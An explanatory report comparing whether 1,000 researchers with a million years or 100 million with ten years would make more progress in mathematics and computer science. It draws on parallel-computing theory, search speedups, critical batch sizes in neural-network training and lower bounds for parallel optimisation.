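# Many slow researchers or a few fast ones: which makes more progress in mathematics and computer science?

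## What exactly is being compared?

Research takes people and time, and up to a point one can substitute for the other. Ten mathematicians may finish in a year what would take one of them a decade, or they may spend the year duplicating each other's work. Economists who study science ask how far this substitution can go, and computer scientists face a version of the same question whenever they split a job among many processors. In an extreme case, suppose 1,000 people each had a million years to work on mathematics and computer science, and another 100 million people each had ten years. Which group would make more progress?

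The totals match on purpose. If a person-year is one person working for one year of their own experienced time, then

1,000 × 1,000,000 = 100,000,000 × 10 = 1,000,000,000 person-years.

In this report, the 1,000 people are the small fast group and the 100 million are the large slow group. The large group has 100,000 times as many members, but each has only 1/100,000 as much working time as a member of the small group, so the total labour is the same. Any difference in results must come from how that labour is arranged.

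A billion person-years is a lot of work for either group. *How much is 1.8 million years of work?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, roughly estimates that mathematicians together do just over 400 years of work per day. At that rate, the whole profession would take about 2.5 million days, or several thousand years, to do a billion person-years of work.

MacIver (2021) poses a smaller version of the same trade-off in a blog post about the Collatz conjecture. (The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it's even or triple it and add one when it's odd, you always reach 1.) Suppose a proof takes 1,000 mathematician-years. Can 100 mathematicians do it in ten years, or does one mathematician have to work for the full thousand because each piece builds on the last? MacIver treats the amount of work as a separate question. People would have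 to do more work than ends up in the proof, since nobody knows beforehand which other fields will matter. It seems that many people could share that extra exploration, but not a chain of steps that each depend on the one before.

There is a simple model in which the arrangement makes no difference at all. *Adding cooks to the broth* starts from a goal that needs k key ideas and a constant chance p that a year of one researcher's work produces one. Over N researcher-years, the chance of success is

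Pr(at least k ideas) = Σ C(N, n) pⁿ (1 − p)^(N − n),

where n runs from k to N and C(N, n) counts the ways to pick the n lucky years. If researchers' luck is independent, N is just people times years. Both groups have N = 1 billion, so they tie exactly. The tie depends on some strong assumptions, though: no idea needs another idea first, no two people waste time finding the same one, and nobody gets better (or staler) with practice. All of these are false to some degree, and the comparison turns on how false.

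### Two readings of a million years

On a literal reading, the small fast group works for a million calendar years, while the large slow group stops after ten. Members of the small group can start a computation and come back for the answer in a thousand years. "Fast" is the wrong word for them in this case, and anyone who wants results within a lifetime would pick the large group, regardless of which group makes more progress in the end.

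On the other reading, the 1,000 are minds that run 100,000 times faster than ours, and both groups work for the same ten years. Wall-clock time is what an ordinary clock measures, and subjective time is what the sped-up mind experiences. Ten wall-clock years give each mind its million subjective years, and one wall-clock day gives it about 274 years of thought. But experiments and computers still run at ordinary speed, so a mind that runs a one-hour program waits more than eleven subjective years for it to finish.

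The sped-up reading has some practical relevance. If Anyone Builds It's *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a web supplement to a book on AI risk, claims that physics permits minds tens of thousands of times faster than human ones, if not far more. An owner of AI systems might also be able to trade numbers for speed. Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence* estimates that automated researchers could go from about 5 to about 100 times human speed if the owner ran fewer copies, in this case a million.

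The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) names the strengths of each group. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group post that summarises the book's third chapter, a speed superintelligence does what a human does, only faster, and the outside world seems very slow to it. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that interact. It does best on tasks that divide into parts that can be worked on in parallel, and it improves with more intellects or better organisation. Bostrom also describes a quality superintelligence, which can do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice at any speed. This comparison excludes that form because both groups consist of people with ordinary minds.

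The match with the two groups is close but imperfect, because 1,000 fast people are still a small collective. Bostrom also argues that each form could eventually build the others, so that all of them could reach the same results even though they differ in what they can do directly. A group with a million years could plausibly have enough time to do this.

In an example from the same post, someone who works at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner. Ten people searching at normal speed find it only a bit sooner than one would, and how much sooner depends on how much they vary and whether they think of a clever way to split the search. Unlike extra speed, extra people help only if the task can be divided, and they then have to spend time talking to each other.

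### Research as a search

Picturing research as a search helps show which tasks can be divided among researchers. *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, on Read the Sequences, describes invention as hitting small targets in a large space of possible designs. Randomly rearranging the parts of a car will almost never produce something that travels, let alone something as good as the car. From here on, a "search space" means the set of all candidate solutions, with a rule for which ones are neighbours and a score for each.

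Take programs that put a list of numbers in order. Every possible program is a candidate. Two programs are neighbours if a change to one line turns one into the other. The score is the number of comparisons the program makes, in the worst case, on a list of 1,000 numbers. Fewer is better, and a program that gets the order wrong gets the worst score there is. (Calling a ready-made sorting routine is cheating.)

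A crude bubble sort walks along a list, compares each number with the next one and swaps the two if they're in the wrong order. For a list of 1,000 numbers, it makes 999 passes of 999 comparisons each, or 998,001 in total. But each pass moves the largest remaining number to its final place, so the next pass can stop one position earlier. Changing one line to do this cuts the total to 999 + 998 + … + 1 = 499,500. A programmer who repeatedly tries single-line changes and keeps any that reduce the number of comparisons is hill climbing.

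Eventually no single change helps. The program has reached a local optimum, meaning it is better than all its neighbours but not necessarily the best in the space. Here it is far from the best. Merge sort, which splits the list in half, sorts each half the same way and then merges them, needs at most 8,977 comparisons for the same list. Getting from bubble sort to merge sort means replacing nearly every line, and the half-converted programs don't sort anything, so a search that accepts only improvements won't get there.

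The same example shows the difference between parallel and serial work. Suppose the program has 1,000 possible single-line changes and each takes an hour to test. One programmer needs 1,000 hours to find the best change, and 1,000 programmers need one hour. Testing the changes is parallel work, since no programmer has to wait for another's result. But the next round of changes starts from the winner of this one, so the rounds must be done in order, which makes them serial work. If a good program is 40 such improvements away, the 1,000 programmers need 40 hours. The serial depth of a problem is the length of its longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before, which is 40 here.

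More programmers can save some of that time by guessing ahead. A million of them could test every pair of successive changes at once and finish in 20 hours. Testing three changes at a time would take a billion programmers, ten times as many as the large slow group has. So extra people can replace serial steps, but in this example each further step they guess ahead requires a thousand times as many programmers.

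*An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model* uses a search space with n dimensions to model how AI abilities might grow. It pairs hill climbing with brute force, where the searcher tries candidates without using what earlier ones revealed. Brute force parallelizes almost perfectly, which is one reason the choice between many slow researchers and a few fast ones depends on the problem.

### What the question leaves open

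The thought experiment has no answer until someone fills in several details, and a few of them could decide it alone.

The comparison depends on how the 1,000 are chosen. If they are the best of the 100 million, each is one in 100,000, and in a field where a handful of people make most of the discoveries, this choice may matter more than the million years. The comparison is cleanest if both groups come from the same pool of trained researchers. They need to be trained already because a degree and a doctorate would take up most of the slow group's ten years, leaving little time to discover anything.

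The comparison also depends on whether the 1,000 researchers live through the whole million years or die and leave the work to successors. With careers of forty years, a million years is 25,000 generations, and each has to learn what the previous one knew before it can add anything. Researchers who live on avoid this relearning, but they would have to stay interested for a very long time, and no one has any experience of that.

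Sharing matters at least as much. If nobody shares results, the large slow group is 100 million separate ten-year projects and cannot make any discovery that takes eleven person-years. If everybody shares, the large group produces far more than its members can read. Suppose each person writes one paper a year. A member of the small fast group can read all 1,000 papers at about three a day, while a member of the large slow group who reads at the same pace sees roughly one paper in 90,000. People who can't keep up with each other's work will often repeat it. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that a second copy of the same algorithm is worth almost nothing, because everyone can already use the first. Extra researchers help only as far as they can divide the research into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

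The comparison must also specify what tools each group has. If each person gets one computer, the large slow group has 100,000 times as many machines as the small fast group. On the sped-up reading, both groups have only ten years to run them, but on the literal reading, the small fast group could spend its first few centuries building better ones.

The hardest detail to settle is what counts as progress. Computer scientists can sometimes measure it. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) treats better algorithms as progress because they let scientists tackle larger problems and explore new domains. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation* describes the well-known case of a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. That is a speedup of roughly 43 million times, though it includes gains from faster machines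 as well as better algorithms.

Progress in mathematics is harder to measure. New definitions and concepts are a large part of the work, as Putera records in *Mo Putera's Shortform* when discussing a proof by an AI system, and the obvious method, counting theorems, leaves them out. The mathematician William Thurston, in a passage that Nielsen quotes, describes how a group advances with a shared collection of ideas until certain theorems are almost bound to follow, whoever proves them. If that's right, a theorem count credits the last step and misses most of what the group achieved. This matters here because a crowd may be very good at proving theorems that are nearly within reach but much worse at producing the ideas that brought them there.

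### The case for serial speed

Some argue that researchers' speed matters much more than their number wherever they can check ideas quickly and cheaply, say in under a second and for less than a cent. Pure mathematics and software supposedly qualify. Particle physics, where a collider run can cost over a million dollars, does not, and neither does spaceflight, where a launch takes years to plan. The reasons given for this view vary in quality and still need testing.

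The best argument for a few fast researchers is that new ideas build on old ones. Someone working serially can check one idea and use the result to choose the next, while many people working at once can build only on what was known before the round began. The sorting example illustrates the same point. The strength of this argument depends entirely on how long the chains of dependent ideas are in real research.

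Another reason is that sustained focus is rare. Most people stop improving once they are good enough. Ten years of steady effort might put someone among the top thousand in the world at a task, so a thousand years might produce something no one has seen. That may be true, but each member of the large slow group gets ten years too. The argument also assumes that the long-lived researchers won't lose interest as everyone else does.

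The argument also relies on diminishing returns from adding researchers. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train or run an AI model seems to add a fixed amount of performance, and each tenfold increase in the number of researchers may do the same. If so, 100,000 times as many researchers would add only five of these fixed amounts. This is a guess by analogy with AI models, and it favours the small, fast group only if extra years don't bring the same diminishing returns.

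The weakest reason for favoring a few fast researchers requires a proportional gain from more people but only some gain from more time. The argument is that there is no good evidence that a country with ten times the population produces ten times the intellectual output, while ten years of research plainly produce more than one year does.

The premise about checking is also doubtful, though it fits some problems well. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) explains that the problems computer scientists call NP are easy to check once someone has solved them, like a Sudoku. Running a sorting program on a test list takes moments. An ordinary written proof has to convince human readers, who can miss errors for a very long time. Gwern, in *Mathematical mistake/error-rates limit our understanding of rare risks*, gives the example of David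 Hilbert, who found errors in Euclid's proofs that no one had noticed before, though the theorems were still true. Software can check a proof quickly once someone has written it in a formal language, but no comparable test exists for whether a new definition will be useful, and a researcher may need years of further work to find out.

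## Can a small fast group do everything a large slow one can?

Another argument for the small fast group is that one fast worker can do the jobs of many slow workers by taking them in turn, but many slow workers can't get through a long chain of dependent steps in a short time. If this is right, the small group can do everything the large group can, as well as some things the large group can't. This argument doesn't depend on how quickly anyone can check an idea.

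Computer scientists call the first half of this the principle of simulation. *Superlinear Performance In Real-Time Parallel Computation* (Akl, 2006) traces it to Alan Turing. One processor can imitate n processors by doing the first step of each, then the second step of each, and so on, which takes at most n times as long. In the same way, each member of the small group can stand in for 100,000 members of the large one. She does the first day's work of all 100,000, one after another, then the second day's. Doing ten years of work for each of them takes her a million years, which is exactly how long she has. On the sped-up reading, she also keeps pace with the people she replaces, because 100,000 days of her work fit into one wall-clock day.

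### Work and depth

To make the argument exact, let W be the total number of steps in a task and D its serial depth, and suppose each of p workers does one step per unit of time. However many workers there are, they need at least D units. They also need at least W/p, since p workers do at most p steps at a time. Brent, in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions*, proved that they can get close to both limits:

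time on p workers ≤ D + (W − D)/p.

To prove this, we sort the steps into D rounds so that each step needs only results from earlier rounds. Let sᵢ be the number of steps in round i. The p workers finish that round in sᵢ/p units of time, rounded up, which is at most (sᵢ + p − 1)/p. Since the sᵢ add up to W, all D rounds together take at most (W + D(p − 1))/p = D + (W − D)/p.

The sorting program that was 40 improvements away is a good example. Each of the 40 rounds has 1,000 one-hour tests, so W is 40,000 hours and D is 40 hours. With 300 programmers, a round takes four hours, though most of them have nothing to do in the last hour. The whole job takes 160 hours, which is between the lower limit W/p of about 133 hours and Brent's bound of about 173.

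Now take a task that fills the large slow group's ten years. W is a billion person-years, and suppose D is the full ten years. The small fast group needs at most

10 + (1,000,000,000 − 10)/1,000 ≈ 1,000,010 years.

So the small group might overrun its million years by ten years, or one part in 100,000. The ten years allow for steps whose work doesn't divide evenly among the 1,000 people. If all 100 million people have something to do at every step, the work divides evenly and the small group finishes on time.

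The gap is enormous in the other direction. Suppose a proof takes one mathematician eleven years because each step depends on the one before. W is only eleven person-years, and the large group has a billion. But D is also eleven years, so the large group can't finish the proof before it stops at ten. The small group could follow a chain like this for a million years.

However, D is a property of a method, and a problem may have several methods. Madden (2010), in *Parallel Computing*, contrasts adding two lists of numbers, where every sum can happen at once, with the usual loop for the Fibonacci sequence, where each term is the sum of the two before it. Extra processors hardly help with that loop. But simple formulas give terms 2k and 2k + 1 from terms k and k + 1, so about 20 doublings reach the millionth term. The large group is unable to do a task only if every method it has the resources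 to use is more than ten years deep, and that is much harder to establish than the depth of the method currently in use.

Reducing depth often means doing more work. *Limits to Parallel Computation* (Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo, 1995) describes sorting by ranking. For 1,000 numbers, a million processors compare every number with every other at once. They then count how many others each number is larger than, which gives its place in the sorted list. Counting by adding in pairs takes ten rounds, so the whole sort takes eleven, while the last merge in an ordinary merge sort can take 999 comparisons in a row. But ranking uses about a million comparisons, and merge sort needs at most 8,977. A fast worker who simulated the million processors instead of using merge sort would waste nearly all her time. Simulation guarantees the small group a minimum level of performance, but the group can often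 do better with a method that suits it.

### Which problems can a crowd speed up?

Complexity theorists, who classify problems by the resources needed to solve them, have a formal version of this question. The class P contains the problems that one processor can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most about some fixed power of the input size n. NC contains the problems that parallelize very well, which means that a polynomial number of processors can solve them in time that grows only as a power of log n. Sorting is in NC, as the ranking method shows. By the simulation argument, everything in NC is also in P, since one processor can simulate polynomially many and still finish in polynomial time.

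Whether every problem in P is also in NC is an open question. Most of the evidence concerns the P-complete problems, which are the hardest in P to parallelize. Any problem in P can be translated quickly into any P-complete one, so a highly parallel method for one P-complete problem would give a highly parallel method for every problem in P. Nobody has found such a method, and Greenlaw and colleagues say the P-complete problems are probably inherently sequential.

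The main example is evaluating a circuit, which means working out the output of a network of simple logic gates from its inputs. Suppose a circuit has a billion gates in ten layers of 100 million, and each gate takes its inputs from the layer before. If each person evaluates one gate per step, the large slow group of 100 million people finishes in ten steps, and the small fast group of 1,000 takes a million. If the billion gates are instead arranged in a million layers of 1,000, both groups take a million steps when they work layer by layer, and 99.999% of the large group is idle at any moment. Some circuits of this shape have shortcuts, but if P and NC differ, no highly parallel method handles all circuits.

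This makes it plausible that some problems are easy for anyone with enough time, but that a crowd would barely speed them up. It's weak evidence that research is like that. If the conjecture is true, P-completeness rules out a parallel method that is fast on every instance, but some instances, such as the ten-layer circuit, still parallelize perfectly. A method can also miss the strict standard for "fast" used here and still give a large speedup. A problem with n³ steps of work and a depth of n might be P-complete, yet n² workers could solve it n² times faster than one. And nobody knows whether the problems researchers work on are in P. Trying every possible proof up to some length, for example, takes an astronomical amount of work but has very little depth.

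The catalogue in *Limits to Parallel Computation* has a section on local optimality, which suggests that hill climbing may be hard to divide among many workers. However, some of the difficulty in this area comes from asking for one particular answer. Suppose a host goes down a list of guests and invites each person unless they dislike, or are disliked by, someone already invited. Working out whom the host invites is P-complete. Finding some group of guests who all get along, and to which nobody else could be added, is in NC. A large group may therefore be unable to follow the path one careful worker would take but still reach a result of the same kind, and the result is usually what people care about in research.

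### Searches that seem to break the rule

Some experiments seem to contradict the simulation argument. One searcher should be able to copy the work of p searchers in p times the time, so p searchers should never be more than p times as fast as one. Yet Speckenmeyer, Monien and Vornberger, in *Superlinear speedup for parallel backtracking*, observed average speedups greater than this. They used a ring of processors to look for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. The processors searched by backtracking, which means following a series of choices to a dead end, then returning to the last choice and trying another option. Rao and Kumar (1993), in *On The Efficiency Of Parallel Backtracking*, found the same thing in mathematical models and in experiments on several parallel machines. For simple backtracking, the average speedup was proportional to the number of processors when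 solutions were evenly spread through the search space, and greater when they weren't.

A small search tree shows how this happens. It has two branches with 1,000 candidates each, and the only solution is the tenth candidate in one of them. A lone searcher finishes the left branch before starting the right. Two searchers take one branch each. A different lone searcher alternates, checking one candidate on the left, then one on the right.

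| Who searches | Steps if the solution is on the left | Steps if it is on the right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One searcher, left branch first | 10 | 1,010 | 510 |
| Two searchers, one per branch | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| One searcher who alternates | 19 | 20 | 19.5 |

On average, two searchers are 51 times as fast as the single searcher who starts on the left, but slightly less than twice as fast as the one who alternates. So nearly all of the apparent advantage comes from the order in which the first searcher looked at the candidates, which she can change without help.

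Extra searchers can also be nearly useless. *Search Algorithms for Discrete Optimization Problems*, by Grama, Gupta and colleagues, gives an example of a tree in which one processor reaches the goal after generating seven nodes, while two processors generate 12 between them because one of the two searches a part of the tree that a single processor would never have reached. In another of the paper's examples, the second processor does help, and the two reach the goal after generating nine nodes between them, compared with 13 for one processor.

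*Going Superlinear*, an article in the programming magazine *Dr. Dobb's*, explains the large speedups by clustering. Suppose a million items include 1,000 answers, and 100 workers search 10,000 items each. If all the answers are in ten of the workers' ranges, those ten workers are ten times as likely to succeed on each try. The article therefore multiplies the usual hundredfold speedup by ten, which isn't quite right because the other 90 workers now have no chance. Together, the workers need about ten rounds on average whether or not the answers are clustered. Clustering does slow down a lone searcher who checks the ranges in order. She needs about 1,000 checks if the answers are evenly spread, but about 82,000 if they are clustered, because she has to get through about eight empty ranges first. If she takes one item from each range in turn, she needs only about 1,000 checks again, and the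 100 workers are about 100 times as fast as she is.

The same arithmetic applies to a real search. In *Expected Gains from Parallelizing Constraint Solving*, Hogg and Williams tried to colour networks of 100 nodes with three colours so that no two linked nodes matched. Their program broke ties at random, so runs on the same network could take very different amounts of time. On one network a run took 15,122 steps on average, with many short runs and a few extremely long ones. Ten independent runs, stopped as soon as one succeeded, were 76 times as fast, taking about 200 steps each, or 2,000 in total. A lone searcher who rotated among ten runs would also need about 2,000 steps, so ten searchers working in parallel would be only ten times as fast as she was.

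She could do better still by abandoning any run that reached 412 steps and starting again. This brought the average down to about 410 steps, so ten searchers were only about twice as fast as one who used the best cutoff. But unlike rotating among runs, this method requires knowing that cutoff. Hogg and Williams found it by running the search thousands of times, and nobody has that information about a new problem.

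On another of their networks, every run took about the same time, 55,302 steps on average, and ten searchers were only 1.1 times as fast as one. The ten searchers did about 500,000 steps of work in total to finish about 5,000 steps sooner. Gains were similarly modest on most of the hard networks they tested. In cases like these, a small group does better to run one search than to reproduce all of a large group's searches, because a single run gets the answer with about a tenth of the work.

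### What the argument takes for granted

The simulation theorem is about idealised processors, and it applies to people only if several assumptions hold. Akl compares machines with the same kind of processor and the same total memory. Otherwise a parallel machine can be faster simply because it is bigger, and Dr. Dobb's' *Super Linearity and the Bigger Machine* notes that a more parallel program often gets a disproportionate share of the hardware. A hundred million people can remember far more than a thousand can, so the small group would have to keep most of what the large group knows in writing.

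The small fast group would also have to switch between roles without losing time. Brent leaves out the time that processors spend fetching data and communicating. Here, that means ignoring the time the large group spends passing results among 100 million people and the time members of the small group spend picking up where they left off. A member who does one day's work for each of 100,000 people returns to the first of them after about 274 years. If she spends an hour rereading notes before each eight-hour day, the million years of work take 1,125,000. Longer turns mean less rereading, but she then waits longer for the other roles' findings, and the gap before each return grows in proportion. Switching can slow computers too. Dr. Dobb's points out that a program that keeps jumping around a search space uses memory less efficiently, has more to keep track of, and may leave a promising region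 just before finding something there.

The argument also assumes that the 1,000 can think of everything the 100 million would have. A processor can exactly simulate any other processor of the same type, but a person who takes on 100,000 roles still brings the same habits of mind to each.

Finally, the simulation principle assumes that the task doesn't change or expire while the lone worker is doing it. All of Akl's exceptions to the principle involve data that keep arriving or deadlines that someone can miss. Five people clear a snowy driveway more than five times as fast as one person if it's still snowing, because more snow falls while the lone shoveller works. One pursuer on a circular track never catches someone who runs away at the same speed, but two pursuers who go in opposite directions always do, even if both are slower than the person they are chasing. In mathematics, a theorem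 can still be proved later, and unsolved problems don't accumulate because someone takes a long time over them. But a sped-up worker does have to wait for computer experiments. She can work in her other 99,999 roles in the meantime, provided the small group has as many computers as the large one. If she is following a single chain in which each step needs the result of the last experiment, however, she has nothing else to do while she waits.

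## How much does progress depend on steps that must come one after another?

A small fast group can finish a chain of dependent steps that a large slow group doesn't have time for. How much the speed helps depends on what makes each step slow. Adding people speeds up the search for the next advance. But researchers also have to understand an advance and check it before they can build on it, and each has to understand it for herself.

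### A chain of discoveries

Suppose each advance needs the one before it. Each researcher has a chance p per year of finding the next advance, independently of everyone else. Once someone finds it, everyone needs at least τ years to absorb and check it before they can look for the one after that. N researchers wait 1/(Np) years on average for a discovery, so in T years they complete about

steps = T / (τ + 1/(Np)).

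If τ is half a year and p is one in a million, a lone researcher needs a million years on average to find one advance. The small fast group waits 1,000 years for each advance, so the extra half-year to absorb it hardly matters, and the group makes about 1,000 steps in its million years. The large slow group finds each advance in less than four days but then spends half a year absorbing it, so it makes about 20 steps in ten years.

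If p is one in a billion, the small group waits a million years for a discovery and the large group waits ten. Each group makes about one step, with a nearly 40% chance of making none.

The small group never loses in this model, and counting the labour shows why. Finding an advance takes 1/p person-years on average, whichever group does it. Absorbing it takes τ years of everyone's time, which is Nτ person-years, or 500 for the small group and 50 million for the large one. Both groups have NT = 1 billion person-years to spend, and the formula becomes

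steps = NT / (Nτ + 1/p).

With NT fixed, a larger N can only increase the denominator. (By the same logic, one person with a billion years would do at least as well as 1,000 people with a million, which suggests that the model leaves out some of what makes colleagues useful.)

At the critical group size, N* = 1/(pτ), finding an advance takes as long as absorbing it. The maximum speed is one step every τ years, and a group of this size moves at half that speed. A group ten times as large reaches 91% of the maximum, and adding more people after that helps very little. Doubling a group far below N* doubles its speed, but doubling one far above N* barely changes it, so no single value fits λ, the exponent economists often use to describe the loss from working in parallel.

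| Chance of a discovery per person-year | Critical group size | Steps by the small fast group | Steps by the large slow group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 | 667,000 | 20 |
| 1 in 1 million | 2 million | 1,000 | 20 |
| 1 in 50 million | 100 million | 20 | 10 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 2 billion | 1 | 1 |

The small group makes (100,000,000 + N*)/(1,000 + N*) times as many steps as the large one, so its advantage depends only on the critical group size, N*. Quicker checking can shrink that advantage by raising N*. If people could absorb an advance in a day instead of half a year, and p stayed at one in a million, N* would rise to 365 million, and the large group would make about 785 steps for every 1,000 the small group made. Quick checking therefore favours a few fast researchers only if it also makes discoveries much more frequent, for example by letting each person try more ideas in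 a year.

The model's most questionable assumption is that there is only one chain. Suppose instead that the researchers are spread evenly over m separate chains and don't have to absorb advances in chains other than their own. The total number of steps is then T/(τ/m + 1/(Np)). With 1,000 chains and p at one in a million, the large group makes about 950 steps and the small group about 1,000. But the small group could also put everyone on one chain and make about 1,000 steps along it, while the large group can't make more than 20 steps along any chain, however it assigns its people. So the two groups would do about equally well in a broad field with short chains, but if a field's best results lie at the end of a long chain, only the small group can reach them.

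### The same curve in neural-network training

Nobody has measured p or τ for mathematics, but computer scientists have measured a very similar curve in the training of neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which training changes to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's errors. At each step, a computer uses a batch of examples to estimate the gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss changes fastest. Many processors can share the examples in a batch, but each step starts from the numbers that the previous step produced. The examples in a batch therefore correspond to researchers, and the steps to advances.

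McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out how much a larger batch helps. Let G be the true gradient, H the matrix that describes how the loss curves, and Σ the covariance of the gradients from single examples. A batch of B examples gives an estimate of G with covariance Σ/B. If the current loss is L, the expected loss after a step of size ε is approximately

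L − ε|G|² + ½ε²(GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B).

The term with B in it is the harm done by noise, which shrinks as the batch grows. Choosing the best ε gives

improvement per step = maximum improvement / (1 + B_noise/B), where B_noise = tr(HΣ)/(GᵀHG).

The speed of the chain of discoveries has the same form, with N in place of B and N* in place of B_noise, but for a different reason. In the chain, one person's discovery is enough for everyone, whereas in training every example contributes a little to an average. Over a whole run, training at the critical batch size takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples, just as a group of the critical size takes twice the minimum time and twice the minimum labour.

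McCandlish and his colleagues tested the formula by training networks at many batch sizes and tuning the step size for each. It fitted most of the results well. The critical batch size ranged from about 20, for a network that compressed and rebuilt pictures of house numbers, to over ten million for one that played the team game Dota 2. (The Dota figure is a lower bound because measuring the full curve would have taken too much computation.) The critical batch size also typically grew at least tenfold during a training run. At the start, a few examples are enough to show how to adjust the network, but later improvements take more examples to detect. If research also gets harder as it advances, p falls and the critical group size rises. A mature field could then use far more people than a young one, but a large group would still have to get through the early steps, when most of its members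 add little.

Later work has kept the idea of a critical batch size but revised how to measure it. The 2018 derivation assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam, a different method. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the limit directly. They continued training two language models from versions saved at different points, trying several batch sizes for two billion tokens (words or pieces of words) each. They defined the critical batch size as the largest that kept the loss within 0.01 of what smaller batches achieved. It started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at around 17 million tokens. The noise formula's estimates were too low by several orders of magnitude. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) therefore treats the formula as a useful intuition for where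 the curve bends, not as an exact estimate. Merrill's team used their measurements to plan a training run that started with small batches and doubled the size twice. It reached a slightly better loss with 43% fewer steps.

Longer training runs need more steps, even with larger batches. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses an earlier measurement in which the critical batch size grows as the amount of training data to the power 0.47. At that rate, a run with 100 times as much data can use batches about nine times as large but still needs more than eleven times as many steps.

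One result is less favourable to the small group. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studied models that produce text by repeatedly repairing a corrupted version of it. For a given model size and target loss, training needed a minimum number of steps, as expected, but also a minimum batch size. With smaller batches, training didn't reach the target even when the step size was well chosen. In the chain of discoveries, any group can make the next discovery given enough time. But if research requires a minimum group size, a smaller group could fail however long it works.

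### When more questions per round don't help

These measurements don't rule out a better way to use a large batch. For one kind of search, mathematicians have proved that there is none, up to a certain number of steps. The task is to find the lowest point of a convex function, which is shaped like a bowl and has no local optima to get stuck in. In each round, the searcher can choose many points, and she learns the height and slope at each of them only when the round is over. The bowl may have sharp creases, so she can infer little about the slope on one side of a crease from the slope on the other.

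In the early 1990s, Arkadi Nemirovski designed bowls that reveal only one useful direction per round. A simplified version starts with N hidden directions v₁, v₂, …, v_N, chosen at random and all at right angles to one another. The height at a point x is the largest of the numbers

vᵢ·x − iγ,

where γ is a small positive number. In a space with very many dimensions, a point chosen without knowledge of vᵢ is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to it, which makes vᵢ·x close to zero. Among the directions the searcher hasn't found yet, the one with the lowest number i then has the largest value, because it has the smallest amount subtracted. So each round can reveal the next hidden direction but none of those after it. Asking a million questions in a round reveals no more than asking one good question.

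Balkanski (2018), in *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization*, proved that for about d^(1/3) rounds in d dimensions, no method that asks polynomially many questions per round does significantly better than ordinary gradient descent, which asks one. Bubeck, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Complexity of Highly Parallel Non-Smooth Convex Optimization*, extended this to about √d rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. They added a "wall" to the function being minimised, which hides the directions a method needs to find from most questions asked far from the centre.

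Suppose each person in either group can ask one question a year about a bowl in ten million dimensions. The large group gets ten rounds of 100 million questions. Bubeck's theorem implies that, whatever method the large group uses, there are bowls of radius 1, with slopes no steeper than 4, where it will almost certainly end up at least 0.079 above the lowest point. One member of the small group, using gradient descent for a million years, gets within about 0.004 of the lowest point of any such bowl.

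Extra questions do help past √d rounds. A searcher can ask about many points near each other and average the answers, which smooths out the creases and lets her take better steps. Bubeck and his colleagues found such a method that needs about d^(1/3)/ε^(2/3) rounds to get within ε of the lowest point, compared with 1/ε² for gradient descent. In a million dimensions with ε = 0.001, that is about 10,000 rounds instead of a million, ignoring constants and logarithms. But their guarantee allows for around 10¹⁶ questions in total, ten billion times as many as gradient descent needs. They leave open whether a method with as few rounds could use fewer questions. Unless one can, a group whose total labour is fixed would do much better with gradient descent.

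*Lower Bounds for Parallel and Randomized Convex Optimization* (2018) reports that Nemirovski conjectured a limit for very accurate answers: asking K questions per round can reduce the number of rounds by a factor of only about ln K. With 100 million questions per round, that factor would be about 18. Guessing ahead in the sorting example reduces the number of rounds at a similar rate.

These results all concern the worst possible bowl and a searcher who knows only the answers to her questions about it. A mathematician can usually read the whole problem statement and reason about its structure. The theorems prove that some searches are serial even without local optima, but they don't establish how often research is like that.

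### Climbs that are too long for anyone

On some landscapes, hill climbing fails even though nothing blocks the way up. Suppose n yes-or-no choices describe each candidate, and neighbours differ in one choice. The mathematicians Victor Klee and George Minty found a way to double the length of an uphill path with each new choice. The climber goes through every setting of the old choices, flips the new one, and then goes back through the old settings in reverse. With three choices, the path is

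000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100.

If each candidate scores higher than the one before it, 100 is the only peak, and this climb takes seven steps to reach it. With 20 choices, the climb takes 1,048,575 steps, and with 40 it takes more than a trillion. At one step a year, the small fast group would not finish the 20-choice climb in its million years, and the large slow group would have taken ten steps.

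This path has a shortcut. The start, 000, is next to the peak, 100, so a climber who compares all her neighbours and picks the best one gets there in one step. Other landscapes have no such shortcut. In *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026) built a family of landscapes where every uphill path from a certain starting point is exponentially long. They joined blocks of eight choices into a chain, with links only between neighbouring blocks. From that starting point, no rule for choosing among improvements makes the climb quick, and adding climbers doesn't help as long as they all move uphill one change at a time.

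But because so few choices interact in these landscapes, an algorithm that works through the structure block by block can find the best candidate efficiently. The long climb in this case comes from using hill climbing, and a researcher who noticed the structure could avoid it.

Other landscapes may be hard for every method. In *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, Kaznatcheev (2013) studied a popular model in which each of n features contributes to the score in a way that depends on K other features. When K is at least 2, finding even a local optimum is as hard as any problem in PLS, a class of problems about finding local optima. Most researchers believe that some PLS problems have no polynomial-time solution. If they're right, no method can quickly find a local optimum on all of these landscapes, and a large enough one could take more than a million years.

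Kaznatcheev also described landscapes with a single peak where a climber who picks improvements at random can expect a very long climb, even though every point has a path to the peak of fewer than n steps. A crowd might do well there, because 100 million climbers making different random choices are more likely than a single climber to find a short path.

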